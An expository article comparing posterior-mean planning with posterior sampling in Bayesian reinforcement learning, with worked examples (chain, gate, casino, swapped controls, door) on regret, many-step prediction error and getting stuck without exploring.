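# Posterior sampling versus planning on the average model in reinforcement learning

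## Planning when the environment is unknown

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how to collect reward over many steps. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. If the agent knew exactly how the environment responds, choosing actions would be a pure planning problem, and standard algorithms solve small planning problems exactly. Usually the agent does not know this. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, use an online shop as their running example. A retailer suggests a series of products to a customer, who may add something to the cart, keep browsing or check out. The retailer has to learn the probabilities of these responses from its customers.

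A Bayesian agent that doesn't know its environment assigns probabilities to all the environments it considers possible. A planning algorithm takes only one environment as input, so the agent can average the possible environments into a single model and plan on that, which makes it a mean planner. It can also draw one environment at random according to these probabilities and plan as if it were the true one, which is posterior sampling.

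### States, actions and policies

Reinforcement learning usually models the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, rewards and a transition function P(s'|s,a), the probability that the next state is s' when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A transition function is deterministic if each action in each state leads to only one possible next state, and stochastic otherwise.

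A good small example is the "Chain" problem, which Strens (2000) used as a test in *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*. It has five states in a row and two actions. Action 1 normally moves the agent one state to the right and gives no reward, except in state 5, where the agent stays put and receives a reward of 10. Action 2 normally returns the agent to state 1 from any state and gives a reward of 2. With probability 0.2, the agent slips and the chosen action has the other's effect.

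A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state and, where the time remaining matters, for each step. An episode is a run of fixed length after which the environment resets. A policy's value function gives the expected total reward from a given state to the end of the episode. An optimal policy has the highest value from every state.

Dynamic programming finds an optimal policy by working backwards from the last step. In the chain with one press left, button 1 earns 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 on average in state 5, while in every other state button 2 is better and earns 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. With two presses left in state 4, button 1 is worth 0.8 × 8.4 + 0.2 × (2 + 1.6) = 7.44 and button 2 is worth 0.8 × (2 + 1.6) + 0.2 × 8.4 = 4.56, so the agent should press button 1. Repeating this for every state and every earlier step gives the whole policy. The policy must depend on the step as well as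 the state because, near the end of an episode, the best button depends on how many presses remain. Strens ran the chain without resets, where the optimal policy is always to press button 1. The agent is then in state 5 whenever its last four presses all worked, which is 0.8⁴ or about 41% of the time, and its average reward is about 3.68 per step.

### Prior, posterior and the counting of transitions

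All of that arithmetic used the numbers 0.8 and 0.2. An agent that doesn't know these numbers needs a way to represent its uncertainty about them.

A hypothesis is one fully specified MDP. The agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over hypotheses that represents its beliefs before it sees any data. After each observation, it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results to sum to one. The resulting distribution is the posterior.

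Suppose the agent knows everything about the chain except which button is which. Under hypothesis A, button 1 normally moves the agent right, and under hypothesis B, button 2 does. Each hypothesis starts with probability 0.5. The agent presses button 1 in state 1 and lands in state 2. This outcome has probability 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B, so the posterior on A is now 0.8. If the agent presses button 1 again and moves right again, the posterior on A rises to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94.

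Real problems seldom have only two candidate models. More often any set of transition probabilities is possible, so the agent needs a distribution over probability vectors. The standard choice for a finite number of states is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter α(s') for each possible next state s' and a density proportional to the product of the terms p(s') raised to the power α(s') − 1. After one observed transition to state i, the posterior is again a Dirichlet distribution, with the parameter for state i increased by 1. The parameters therefore behave like counts, and their prior values are pseudo-counts, which stand for transitions the agent pretends to have already seen. The agent keeps a separate set of parameters for each state-action pair. Without better information, a common choice is to set them all to 1, which makes every probability vector equally likely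 at the start. Both *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (2017) and *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) include this prior.

With pseudo-counts α and observed counts n, the mean of each transition probability is

(α(s') + n(s')) / (sum of α + n over all next states).

Suppose the agent knows nothing about button 1 in state 1, so it starts with a pseudo-count of 1 for each of the five states. It presses the button ten times, moving to state 2 eight times and staying in state 1 twice. The parameters are now 3, 9, 1, 1 and 1, which sum to 15, so the mean probabilities are 0.2 for state 1, 0.6 for state 2 and about 0.07 for each of states 3, 4 and 5. The agent has never moved from state 1 to state 3, 4 or 5, yet together these states have a fifth of the probability, all of it from the prior. After a hundred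 presses in the same proportions, they would have under 3%. Prior knowledge can prevent this distortion. In a larger maze problem, Strens told the agent in advance which states it could reach in one move from each location, so the posterior gave no probability to impossible moves.

### Two procedures, one different line

The mean planner needs a single MDP, and the posterior supplies one. The posterior-mean model has the transition function

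P̄(s'|s,a) = E[ P(s'|s,a) | data ],

the average of the transition probability over all hypotheses, each weighted by its posterior probability. Rewards, where the agent is unsure of them, it averages in the same way. With Dirichlet beliefs P̄ is just the fraction above. In the two-button example, when the posterior on hypothesis A is 0.8, the average probability that button 1 moves the agent from state 1 to state 2 is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The probabilities in P̄ still add up to one for each state and action, so the average is itself a legitimate MDP and any planning algorithm will accept it. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, refers to P̄ as the posterior predictive distribution over next states, since it is the agent's best forecast of what one action will do.

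Here are the two procedures next to each other.

```
MEAN PLANNER                        POSTERIOR SAMPLING (PSRL)

start from a prior over MDPs        start from a prior over MDPs
for each episode:                   for each episode:
    M = average over posterior          M = one draw from posterior
    π = optimal policy of M             π = optimal policy of M
    follow π for the episode            follow π for the episode
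    update the posterior                update the posterior
```

PSRL (posterior sampling for reinforcement learning) and the mean planner hold the same beliefs, update them by the same rule and each solve one MDP per episode. They differ only in the line that sets M. In the two-button example, the mean planner would plan on a chain in which button 1 moves right with probability 0.68, a value that appears in neither hypothesis. The sampler would plan on hypothesis A with probability 0.8 and on hypothesis B with probability 0.2. In either case, one button in its chain would move right with probability 0.8.

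With Dirichlet beliefs, the agent draws a vector of probabilities for each state and action. With parameters 3, 9, 1, 1 and 1, it might draw 0.14, 0.71, 0.02, 0.09 and 0.04 in one episode and 0.27, 0.52, 0.11, 0.01 and 0.09 in the next. It keeps the same draw until the episode ends. If the environment never resets, the agent can divide time into artificial episodes and follow one policy throughout each, a construction that appears in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016).

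The same one-line difference appears in problems without states, such as the multi-armed bandit, where an agent chooses repeatedly among a few actions, each with a fixed but unknown probability of reward. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) presents two algorithms for this problem side by side. The "greedy" algorithm sets each unknown probability to its posterior mean, and the other draws it from the posterior. The general name for the sampling approach is Thompson sampling, and PSRL is Thompson sampling with whole MDPs in place of reward probabilities.

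### Regret

To compare learning agents one needs a score. The usual one is regret, the reward an agent loses relative to an agent that knew the true MDP from the start. For an agent that follows policy π_k in episode k,

Regret = sum over episodes k of [ V(π*) − V(π_k) ],

where π* is the optimal policy of the true MDP and V is the expected reward of an episode in the true MDP. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, describe regret as the typical yardstick of the field, in the place that likelihood-based measures hold in classical statistics.

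On the chain, an agent that always presses button 2 earns about 1.60 per step against the optimal 3.68, so its regret keeps growing by roughly 2.07 per step. Strens's experiments included Q-learning as a baseline, which estimates the value of each action directly without building a model. A version that mixed in occasional random actions earned 1602 per thousand steps after seven thousand steps of practice. This is almost exactly what an agent earns by always pressing button 2, so the method had probably settled on doing that. An agent that learns successfully still has regret, but the amount it adds per step shrinks towards zero.

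Regret depends on which MDP is the true one, so Bayesian regret averages it over the agent's prior. Much of the theoretical literature instead uses worst-case regret, the largest regret over a whole class of MDPs, which requires no prior but can be determined by a single difficult environment. An agent may have low Bayesian regret and still do badly in an environment to which its prior gave little weight. Because the learner's actions do not affect the expected reward of an agent that knows the true MDP, the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret also has the highest expected total reward under the prior. In general, neither the mean planner nor PSRL follows this Bayes-optimal policy.

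### Two kinds of uncertainty

An agent in the chain can be unsure where pressing button 1 will take it, either because it doesn't know the probabilities or because it knows them exactly but can't predict whether it will slip this time.

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, and data can remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness within a hypothesis, which would remain even if the agent knew that hypothesis to be true. In the Dirichlet example, the agent's estimate of the probability of moving to state 2 has a standard deviation of about 0.12 after ten presses. After a hundred presses with the same proportions of outcomes, it is about 0.04, and it keeps falling with more presses. The slips remain just as frequent, so the outcome of a single press is still as random as it was at the start. If every hypothesis is deterministic, all of the agent's uncertainty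 is epistemic.

Posterior sampling randomises only over epistemic uncertainty. Russo and colleagues warn that the algorithm is commonly misread as drawing a plausible outcome, when it draws a plausible success probability. Likewise, in the chain, PSRL draws a slip rate at the start of an episode and plans for slips as chance events, without fixing in advance which presses will slip.

### Where the procedures come from

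The sampling idea is older than reinforcement learning. Thompson (1933), in *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, studied how to compare two treatments using small samples. He proposed giving each treatment to a share of patients equal to the current probability that it is the better one, rather than treating both alike up to some point and then dropping one entirely. His follow-up, *On the Theory of Apportionment* (1935), restates the proposal and describes a machine for making the choice. Thompson bent the lid of a cardboard box into a triangle and put ball bearings in it, some dulled with copper sulphate, in numbers set by the trials so far. He then shook the box so that the balls lined up at random, and the order of the two kinds decided the next treatment with exactly the right probability and no calculation. In four simulated runs of 40 trials each, with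 one treatment that always failed and one that failed half the time, the box chose the treatment that always failed 5, 9, 7 and 5 times.

Exact Bayesian planning dates from the 1950s. Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba (1959) treated the controller's information as part of the state, so that dynamic programming could in principle also account for the value of what the controller would learn from an action. This takes too much computation for all but small problems. Planning on an estimate takes less, and is called certainty equivalence. The term comes from adaptive control, where it describes a controller that estimates the unknown parameters and then acts as if the estimates were certain. The estimate need not be a posterior mean. In the example above, the posterior mean probability of moving to state 2 is 0.6, but the observed frequency is 0.8.

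Strens extended sampling to whole MDPs with a method he called Bayesian dynamic programming, which draws one hypothesis per trial, solves it by dynamic programming and follows the resulting policy until the trial ends. For more than a decade, the method had good experimental results but little theory. In *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013) proved a bound on its Bayesian regret. To their knowledge, this was the first guarantee for a reinforcement learning algorithm that does not rely on optimism, the practice of planning on the most favourable model the data allow. They renamed the method PSRL because it is neither Bayes-optimal nor a direct approximation of the Bayes-optimal policy.

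## What averaging transition probabilities does to a model

In the two-button chain, with a posterior of 0.8 on hypothesis A, the mean model correctly gives a probability of 0.68 that the next press of button 1 moves the agent right. But it underestimates the probability that four presses of button 1 take the agent from state 1 to state 5. That probability is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, under A and 0.2⁴, or 0.0016, under B, so the posterior-weighted average is about 0.328. The mean model gives 0.68⁴, or about 0.214, which is about a third too low.

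The discrepancy arises because the outcome of each press is evidence about the next. If the first press moves the agent right, hypothesis A becomes more likely, and the chance that the second press also works rises from 0.68 to 0.765. With further successes it rises to 0.791 and then 0.798, approaching the 0.8 of hypothesis A. In the mean model it stays at 0.68 regardless of earlier outcomes. The true probability of a sequence is the average of a product, E[p₁p₂p₃p₄], whereas the mean model multiplies the averages, E[p₁]E[p₂]E[p₃]E[p₄]. The two are equal when there is only one factor. The mean model therefore correctly describes a different world, which draws a fresh hypothesis from the posterior before every step.

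### One-step and many-step predictions

Statisticians call a prediction of one outcome marginal and a prediction of several outcomes together joint. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) illustrates the difference with two coins. One is fair, and the other always lands the same way, but which way is unknown. For a single flip, the prediction for either coin is even odds. For two flips, the fair coin gives each of the four possible results a probability of 1/4, while the other coin can only give two heads or two tails.

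Averaging can distort predictions over several steps even when the beliefs are not extreme. In an example from *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026), the belief about a coin is split evenly between a heads probability of 0.01 and one of 0.19. A coin known to have the average heads probability, 0.1, lands heads four times in a row with probability 0.0001, but under the split belief the probability is about 0.00065, more than six times as high. The mean of the posterior is enough to predict the next flip, but predicting four heads in a row requires the posterior average of the fourth power of the heads probability, which the mean does not determine.

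Such differences can change which decision is best, even when there is nothing to learn. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) describes a service that recommends two films to a viewer, who belongs to one of two equally likely types. One type almost certainly likes film 1 and dislikes film 2, and the other type has the opposite tastes. Films 3 and 4 appeal moderately to both types. Judged one at a time, films 3 and 4 are better, because the viewer likes each with an average probability of 0.62, compared with 0.5 for film 1 or film 2. But if the service recommends films 3 and 4 together, the viewer has a more than 10% chance of liking neither, while films 1 and 2 together almost always include one that the viewer likes.

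Wen and colleagues also prove a guarantee for decisions whose reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the next τ outcomes. An agent that chooses the best action under its predicted joint distribution loses at most √(2d) in expected reward. Here d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true posterior prediction of the τ outcomes and the agent's own, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For τ = 1, the posterior mean gives d = 0, so the agent loses nothing. For five flips of the coin that always lands the same way, replacing it with a fair coin gives d = log 16, or about 2.8. The bound on the loss is then about 2.4, which is uninformative because the reward cannot exceed 1.

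Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that supervised learning methods can do well on new cases without explicitly tracking epistemic uncertainty, but reinforcement learning methods cannot. Even an agent that sees the whole state of its environment doesn't know which hypothesis about that environment is true, so it is in effect acting with part of the state hidden. Its earlier observations in an episode give it clues to the hidden part. The mean model has no hidden part, so an agent planning on it gains nothing from those clues.

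### Deterministic hypotheses with a stochastic average

The effect is most pronounced when every hypothesis is deterministic. P̄(s'|s,a) is then the total posterior probability of the hypotheses in which action a leads from s to s'. The mean model is therefore random wherever the hypotheses disagree, as Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) state in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*. It then matches none of the hypotheses, and the agent may be certain that it is false.

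Averaging turns epistemic uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, and the two call for different behaviour. Retrying an action that failed because of a random slip makes sense, since the next attempt has the same chance of success as the first, but retrying an action that never works is useless. A lucky success is little evidence about the next attempt, whereas a success in a deterministic environment guarantees that the same action will always work in that state. A planner that uses the mean model treats all its epistemic uncertainty as random slips. It can therefore overrate plans that depend on retrying a failed action and underrate plans that rely repeatedly on the same unknown fact being favourable.

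### When the mean model gives the right value

There are conditions under which none of this causes an error. Write V(s) for the expected reward that a fixed policy earns from state s under one hypothesis. V(s) varies from hypothesis to hypothesis, and its posterior average V̄(s) is what a Bayesian agent should expect from the policy. The mean model has its own value for the same policy. The two are equal under two conditions:

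- Independence: the unknown transition probabilities out of different states are independent under the posterior, so learning about one state teaches the agent nothing about another.
- No return: under every hypothesis, the agent visits each state at most once per episode.

Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, prove this on the way to a result about the variance of values. The proof starts from the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that follow it. If the policy takes action a in state s and earns r there, then under any one hypothesis

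V(s) = r + sum over s' of p(s'|s,a) V(s').

Now average both sides over the posterior. The difficulty is the product on the right, because both p(s'|s,a) and V(s') vary with the hypothesis. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance:

E[ p(s'|s,a) V(s') ] = P̄(s'|s,a) V̄(s') + Cov[ p(s'|s,a), V(s') ].

The value V(s') depends only on the transition probabilities at s' and at the states the agent can reach afterwards. By the no-return condition, s is not one of them. By independence, the probabilities at those other states are independent of p(s'|s,a). The covariance is therefore zero, which leaves

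V̄(s) = r + sum over s' of P̄(s'|s,a) V̄(s').

This is the Bellman equation of the mean model. It has only one solution, so V̄ is the mean model's value.

When the conditions fail, the mean model overestimates the value if the covariance is negative, which happens when moving to s' is most likely under the hypotheses in which s' is worth little. If the covariance is positive, the mean model underestimates the value.

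When both conditions hold, the mean planner's policy is the best possible for a single episode. Even an agent that changed its plans mid-episode could not do better, because nothing it learns in an episode is useful later in the same episode. The mean planner's only remaining fault is that it never explores to benefit later episodes.

The conditions seldom hold exactly. Separate Dirichlet beliefs for each state and action satisfy independence. But Luis and colleagues point out that they violate the no-return condition, because a flat Dirichlet prior gives some probability to every next state, including states the agent has already visited. A neural network that predicts transitions violates independence, because training it on one state changes its predictions for others.

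Making the time step part of the state gives correct values only if the environment has a separate, unrelated set of probabilities for each time step. Luis and colleagues regard the no-return condition as harmless because one can always do this. State 5 at step 3 and state 5 at step 4 then count as different states, so no state ever recurs. But if the probabilities are the same at every step, these copies of a state share the same unknown probabilities, and independence fails instead.

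### A gate that may never open

An agent has to choose between two roads. Road A gives a reward of 0.8. Road B leads to a gate with a reward of 1 behind it, and the agent can't turn back after taking this road. The agent can push the gate up to five times. The gate either opens on every push or never opens, and the agent gives each possibility a probability of 0.5.

Only one transition probability is unknown here, so independence holds trivially. The no-return condition fails because an unsuccessful push leaves the agent where it was. In the mean model, each push opens the gate with probability 0.5, so road B is worth 0.5 with one push, 0.75 with two, 0.875 with three, and 1 − 1/32, or about 0.969, with all five. Its true value is 0.5 however many pushes the agent has, because the gate either always opens or never opens. With two pushes, the error is exactly the covariance in the proof, which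 is between the probability of still being at the gate after the first push and the value of the second push. These are 1 and 0 if the gate never opens, and 0 and 1 if it always opens. The covariance is therefore 0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25, and the mean model overestimates the value by 0.25.

If there is only one episode, taking road B is a serious mistake. The mean planner does so and earns 0.5 on average, when road A would have earned 0.8 for certain. Posterior sampling draws each hypothesis half of the time. It takes road B if it draws the hypothesis that the gate opens and road A otherwise, so it earns 0.65 on average.

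Over many episodes the order reverses, and the mean planner has the lower expected regret. It takes road B in the first episode and learns from the first push whether the gate opens. If the gate opens, the mean planner loses nothing. Otherwise it loses 0.8 once and takes road A from then on, so its expected regret is 0.4. Posterior sampling takes road A in about half of the episodes until it has tried the gate. If the gate opens, posterior sampling spends one episode on average on road A and loses 0.2. If the gate never opens, posterior sampling eventually tries it and loses 0.8 once. Its expected regret is (0.2 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.5, and it falls behind the mean planner in the third episode.

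The mean planner does well here because its mistake leads it to explore. With five or more episodes to come, trying the gate first is the best plan, since the agent can use what it learns in every later episode. But the value of 0.969 does not depend on how many episodes remain. It is the same when only one is left, and the agent should then take road A. If road A were worth 0.98, the mean planner would never try the gate, although trying it would be worthwhile with 50 or more episodes ahead.

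The same kind of overestimate can do much more damage when each failed attempt carries a penalty. Valdettaro and Faisal (2024), in *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation*, describe a casino in which a player pays 1 for every round spent there, including the first. Each round, the player can leave or play. A win pays 10 and ends the game, while a loss keeps the player in the casino for another round. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per round. There is an even chance that the player always wins or always loses. On the mean model, where each play wins half the time, always playing is worth about 7.8. Its true expected value is −45.55, because in the losing game the player pays forever. Leaving at once is worth −1.

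Among policies that cannot remember earlier rounds, the best one is random. It plays with probability about 0.69 each round and is worth about 1.34. Randomising is a crude way to stop losing without remembering past losses. In an ordinary MDP with known probabilities, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one, so planning on the mean model never gives a reason to randomise. A player with a memory would do better still by leaving after the first loss.

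### The error shrinks with data

Both the gate and the casino have all-or-nothing hypotheses. With Dirichlet beliefs the error is usually milder, and Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007) worked out its approximate size for a fixed policy. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report their formula in this form, apart from a term that is zero when rewards depend only on the state and action:

E[V] ≈ V̂ + γ² X̂ Q̂ V̂.

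Here γ is the discount factor, V̂ lists the value of each state in the mean model, and X̂ gives the expected discounted number of visits to each state from each starting state in the same model. Q̂ combines these visit counts with the posterior covariances of the transition probabilities. Entry i of Q̂V̂ is the posterior covariance between the value of the state after i and the number of times the agent will return to i. This is zero if the agent can never return to i, consistent with the no-return condition. Multiplying by X̂ carries the error back to the states from which the agent can reach i.

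The formula comes from a second-order expansion, so it is accurate only when the posterior is fairly narrow. For the gate with unlimited pushes, a discount factor of 0.9 and a uniform posterior over opening probabilities from 0 to 1, the mean model gives a value of 0.818, the formula gives 0.778, and the exact average is 0.744. With the all-or-nothing belief, the average opening probability is still 0.5, so the mean model's value is unchanged, but the formula gives 0.70 and the exact average is 0.45.

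The correction shrinks along with the posterior variances, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of observations. Delage and Mannor (2010) used the approximation to search for good policies under uncertainty. Valdettaro and Faisal criticise this use because the approximation requires the posterior uncertainty to be small, and the correction matters most when the uncertainty is large.

### Swapped controls

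The agent is at the left end of a corridor, with a wall behind it and an exit five steps to the right. It has exactly five moves and gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the exit. One of its two actions, a and b, moves it right and the other moves it left, and this is the same everywhere in the corridor. The agent doesn't know which action is which, so it gives each possibility a probability of 0.5.

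This example violates independence. One unknown fact governs every position, so a single press in any position reveals what both actions do in all the others. (The agent can also return to positions it has left, but this doesn't affect the numbers. After one move in the wrong direction, it can no longer reach the exit in time, so every path that earns a reward visits each position once.)

Always pressing a earns 1 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other, so it is worth 0.5. In the mean model, both actions move right with probability 0.5 from every position, so every plan reaches the exit with probability 1/32, or about 0.031. Of the 32 possible sequences of five presses, all a and all b are actually worth 0.5 each, and the other thirty are worth nothing because any mixture includes a wrong move under either hypothesis. The mean model assigns every sequence the average of these 32 values.

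The covariance is positive because pressing a moves the agent to the next position only under the hypothesis in which a keeps working from there. The error is 0.5 − 0.031 = 0.469, the same size as in the gate example but in the opposite direction.

Suppose the agent can instead take a safe option that gives a reward of 0.3 and ends the episode. The mean planner compares 0.3 with 0.031 and takes the safe option. It learns nothing about the controls by doing so, so its posterior stays the same and it takes the safe option forever, even though it could have received 1 in almost every episode.

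With posterior sampling, the agent values the corridor at 1 whichever hypothesis it draws, so it enters and presses the same button five times. It earns 0.5 on average in the first episode, learns the controls, and earns 1 in every later episode. After ten episodes it has earned 9.5 on average, compared with 3 for the mean planner.

Most of the 9.5 comes from what the agent learned in the first episode, but sampling also does better, 0.5 to 0.3, when there is only one episode and exploration can't help later. The sampled value of 1 is wrong by slightly more than the mean model's 0.031, so the advantage comes from the plan and not from a more accurate value. In each hypothesis, a button that works once will work again, and the optimal policy for that hypothesis uses this fact, which averaging removes from the model. But if the safe option gave a reward of 0.6, an agent with only one episode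 should take it, and posterior sampling would still enter the corridor and get 0.1 less on average.

### Averaging values instead of transitions

The mean planner goes wrong because it averages transition probabilities before planning. An alternative is to calculate values separately under each hypothesis and then average them. Su and Petrik (2024), in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, study this problem for a finite set of hypotheses with given probabilities. They call planning on the averaged transitions the Mean Value Problem and describe it as the simplest method available.

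Steimle and colleagues introduced a better method, Weight-Select-Update (WSU). It works backwards from the last step, as ordinary dynamic programming does, but keeps a separate table of values for every hypothesis. In each state it selects the action whose value is highest on average over the hypotheses. For the gate, the tables contain 1 and 0, the average is 0.5, and the agent takes road A, which is right for a single episode. In the corridor, after choosing a for the later positions, WSU also chooses a for the earlier ones and computes the correct value of 0.5.

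Su and Petrik identify a remaining flaw in WSU. It weights the hypotheses by their initial probabilities in every state, even though the agent's state is evidence about which hypothesis is true. If the agent in the corridor has six steps instead of five, it can press a once and check its position. If it has moved, it keeps pressing a. If it is still against the wall, it presses b five times. This plan always reaches the exit, and it needs no memory, because the agent's position at the second step reveals the controls. WSU assigns both hypotheses a probability of 0.5 even when the agent is still against the wall. If it also breaks every tie in favour of a, it presses a throughout, which has a value of 0.5. The mean model's value for the corridor with six steps is 3/64, or about 0.047.

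Su and Petrik propose a method that reweights the hypotheses in each state by how likely the current policy is to reach that state under each one. They prove that it never does worse than WSU, but it may still stop at a policy that small changes can't improve, even if a larger change might. Finding the policy with the best average return over the hypotheses is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Solving the mean model is easy by comparison, which is a large part of its appeal.

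The reward an agent typically loses by planning on the mean model depends on how much data it has. Valdettaro and Faisal tested this on small random MDPs with five states and five actions. They drew the true transition probabilities from a flat Dirichlet distribution and gave the planners between one and ten observations of each action in each state, with 250 MDPs for each amount of data. One planner solved the mean model. Another started from a slightly randomised version of the mean model's policy and adjusted it step by step to raise its average value over MDPs drawn from the posterior. With few observations, the mean model's policy earned clearly less in the true MDPs. The difference mostly disappeared as the data grew, and with plenty of data the mean model's policy could be slightly better, because the step-by-step search did not always reach the best policy.

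## Why planning on the average model can stop learning

An agent learns about an action by taking it, or by taking another action whose outcome depends on the same unknown facts. The mean planner takes the actions that look best on average, so it gathers little data on the rest. If an action looks poor on average, the planner avoids it, learns nothing new about it, and avoids it again in the next episode. This loop can last forever. It can arise even without the many-step errors of the previous section, when each episode is a single choice and the mean model values that choice correctly.

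### A door that stays shut

In each episode, an agent chooses between a safe reward of 0.6 and a door. The door either always gives a reward of 1 or always gives 0, and the agent assigns these hypotheses probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In the mean model, the door's expected reward is 0.3, which is also the average reward of a single try under the agent's beliefs, so the mean planner takes the safe reward.

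The safe option pays 0.6 under both hypotheses, so receiving that reward is no evidence for either. The posterior stays at 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent makes the same choice again. Even after a million episodes, the agent is no more certain about the door, although trying it once would have shown which hypothesis is true.

The mean planner loses nothing if the door leads to 0 and 0.4 per episode if it leads to 1, so its expected regret after K episodes is 0.3 × 0.4 × K = 0.12K.

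Posterior sampling opens the door whenever it draws the hypothesis that the door leads to 1. Until it does so, its posterior stays the same, so it opens the door with probability 0.3 in each episode. The chance that the door is still unopened after K episodes is 0.7^K. Once the agent has opened the door, it knows the answer and loses nothing more. Its regret has two parts:

- If the door leads to 0, the agent loses 0.6 in the one episode in which it opens the door. This has happened by episode K with probability 1 − 0.7^K, so the contribution is 0.7 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.7^K) = 0.42(1 − 0.7^K).
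- If the door leads to 1, the agent loses 0.4 in each episode that ends with the door still unopened. The expected number of these is 0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7^K = (0.7/0.3)(1 − 0.7^K), so the contribution is 0.3 × 0.4 × (0.7/0.3)(1 − 0.7^K) = 0.28(1 − 0.7^K).

Together they give an expected regret of 0.70(1 − 0.7^K).

| Episodes K | Mean planner, 0.12K | Posterior sampling, 0.70(1 − 0.7^K) |
|---|---|---|
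| 1 | 0.12 | 0.210 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.357 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.460 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.532 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.582 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.618 |
| 7 | 0.84 | 0.642 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.660 |
| 9 | 1.08 | 0.672 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 0.680 |

The mean planner has the higher total expected reward through the fourth episode, and posterior sampling has the higher total from the fifth. In the first episode the mean planner earns 0.6, while posterior sampling earns 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51 on average. But posterior sampling's expected regret never exceeds 0.70, while the mean planner's reaches 12 after a hundred episodes and keeps growing at the same rate. Posterior sampling isn't optimal here either, since with four or more episodes left the agent should open the door at once.

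### Underrated actions stay underrated

If the safe reward were 0.2 instead of 0.6, the mean planner would open the door in the first episode and learn the truth. In general, the mean planner takes actions it overrates, as it did with the road to the gate, and so discovers its mistake, but it may never collect the data that would show it has underrated an action.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, give an exact condition for this kind of failure. Their planner differs slightly from the mean planner: it acts on the single hypothesis that best fits the data, not on an average. They call a hypothesis a decoy for the true one if it meets two requirements:

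- The action that is best under the decoy is not the best one in reality.
- The decoy and the truth agree completely on what happens when the agent takes that action.

If the door really leads to a reward of 1, the hypothesis that it leads to 0 is a decoy. The best action under the decoy is to take the safe reward, which is 0.6 under both hypotheses, so taking it never gives the agent evidence against the decoy. If the door really leads to 0, there is no decoy, because the best action under the other hypothesis is to open the door, and doing so refutes that hypothesis.

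For a finite set of hypotheses, Slivkins and colleagues prove that the planner's regret grows only logarithmically with time if no decoy exists. If one does, some starting data give the planner a positive probability of taking the decoy's action forever, so its expected regret grows in proportion to time. The result extends to MDPs with episodes, where the decoy must predict the same distribution of states and rewards as the true model when the agent follows the decoy's policy. The probability of getting stuck may be very small, and their lower bound on it falls exponentially as the number of actions grows. But the planner can get stuck in almost every instance of several standard families of bandit problems, including those in which the mean reward is a linear function of an action's features.

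The mean planner can also get stuck when no hypothesis is a decoy, because the average can act as one. In the corridor with swapped controls, a planner that acted on either hypothesis would walk towards the exit and learn the controls. The mean planner takes the safe reward instead, which is not the best choice under either hypothesis.

The loop can also occur without random bad luck, and among many people rather than a single agent. In *Exploration and Persuasion*, Slivkins (2024) describes a series of people who each choose what looks best given everyone's earlier experience, as diners do when they read reviews. Suppose there are two restaurants, each equally likely to have any quality from 0 to 1, and one visit reveals a restaurant's quality exactly. The first diner happens to choose restaurant 1. If its quality is above 0.5, every later diner goes there too, because the expected quality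 of restaurant 2 is still 0.5. With probability 1/8, restaurant 2 is the better one and nobody ever finds out. Each diner chose the meal with the highest expected quality, but later diners would have benefited if an earlier one had tried restaurant 2.

### Experiments with greedy and sampling agents

For bandit problems, the mean planner is the "greedy" algorithm that Russo and colleagues compare with Thompson sampling in their tutorial. In one test, three arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and 0 otherwise. Both algorithms start with a uniform prior on each probability. They ran each algorithm in 10,000 simulations of 1,000 periods. By the last period, Thompson sampling chose the best arm in the vast majority of simulations, and its regret per period approached zero. The greedy algorithm often settled on one of the other arms, and its regret per period did not vanish.

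If the greedy algorithm starts with the worst arm, it has a 57% chance of never trying another. Every arm starts with an estimate of 0.5, and the simulations break ties by a random ranking fixed in advance, so the algorithm starts with the top-ranked arm. After s successes and f failures, that arm's estimate is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), which falls below 0.5 only when failures outnumber successes. The algorithm tries another arm only if that happens. For an arm that succeeds with probability p above 0.5, the chance that failures ever outnumber successes is (1 − p)/p, a standard result about random walks. The worst arm has p = 0.7, so its chance of being abandoned is 3/7, and its chance of being played forever is 4/7, or about 57%.

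Over all possible rankings, the greedy algorithm settles on the best arm about 43% of the time, the middle arm 33% and the worst arm 23%. In the remaining 1%, all three estimates fall below 0.5 at some point and the choice is less simple. The algorithm's long-run regret is therefore about 0.08 per period.

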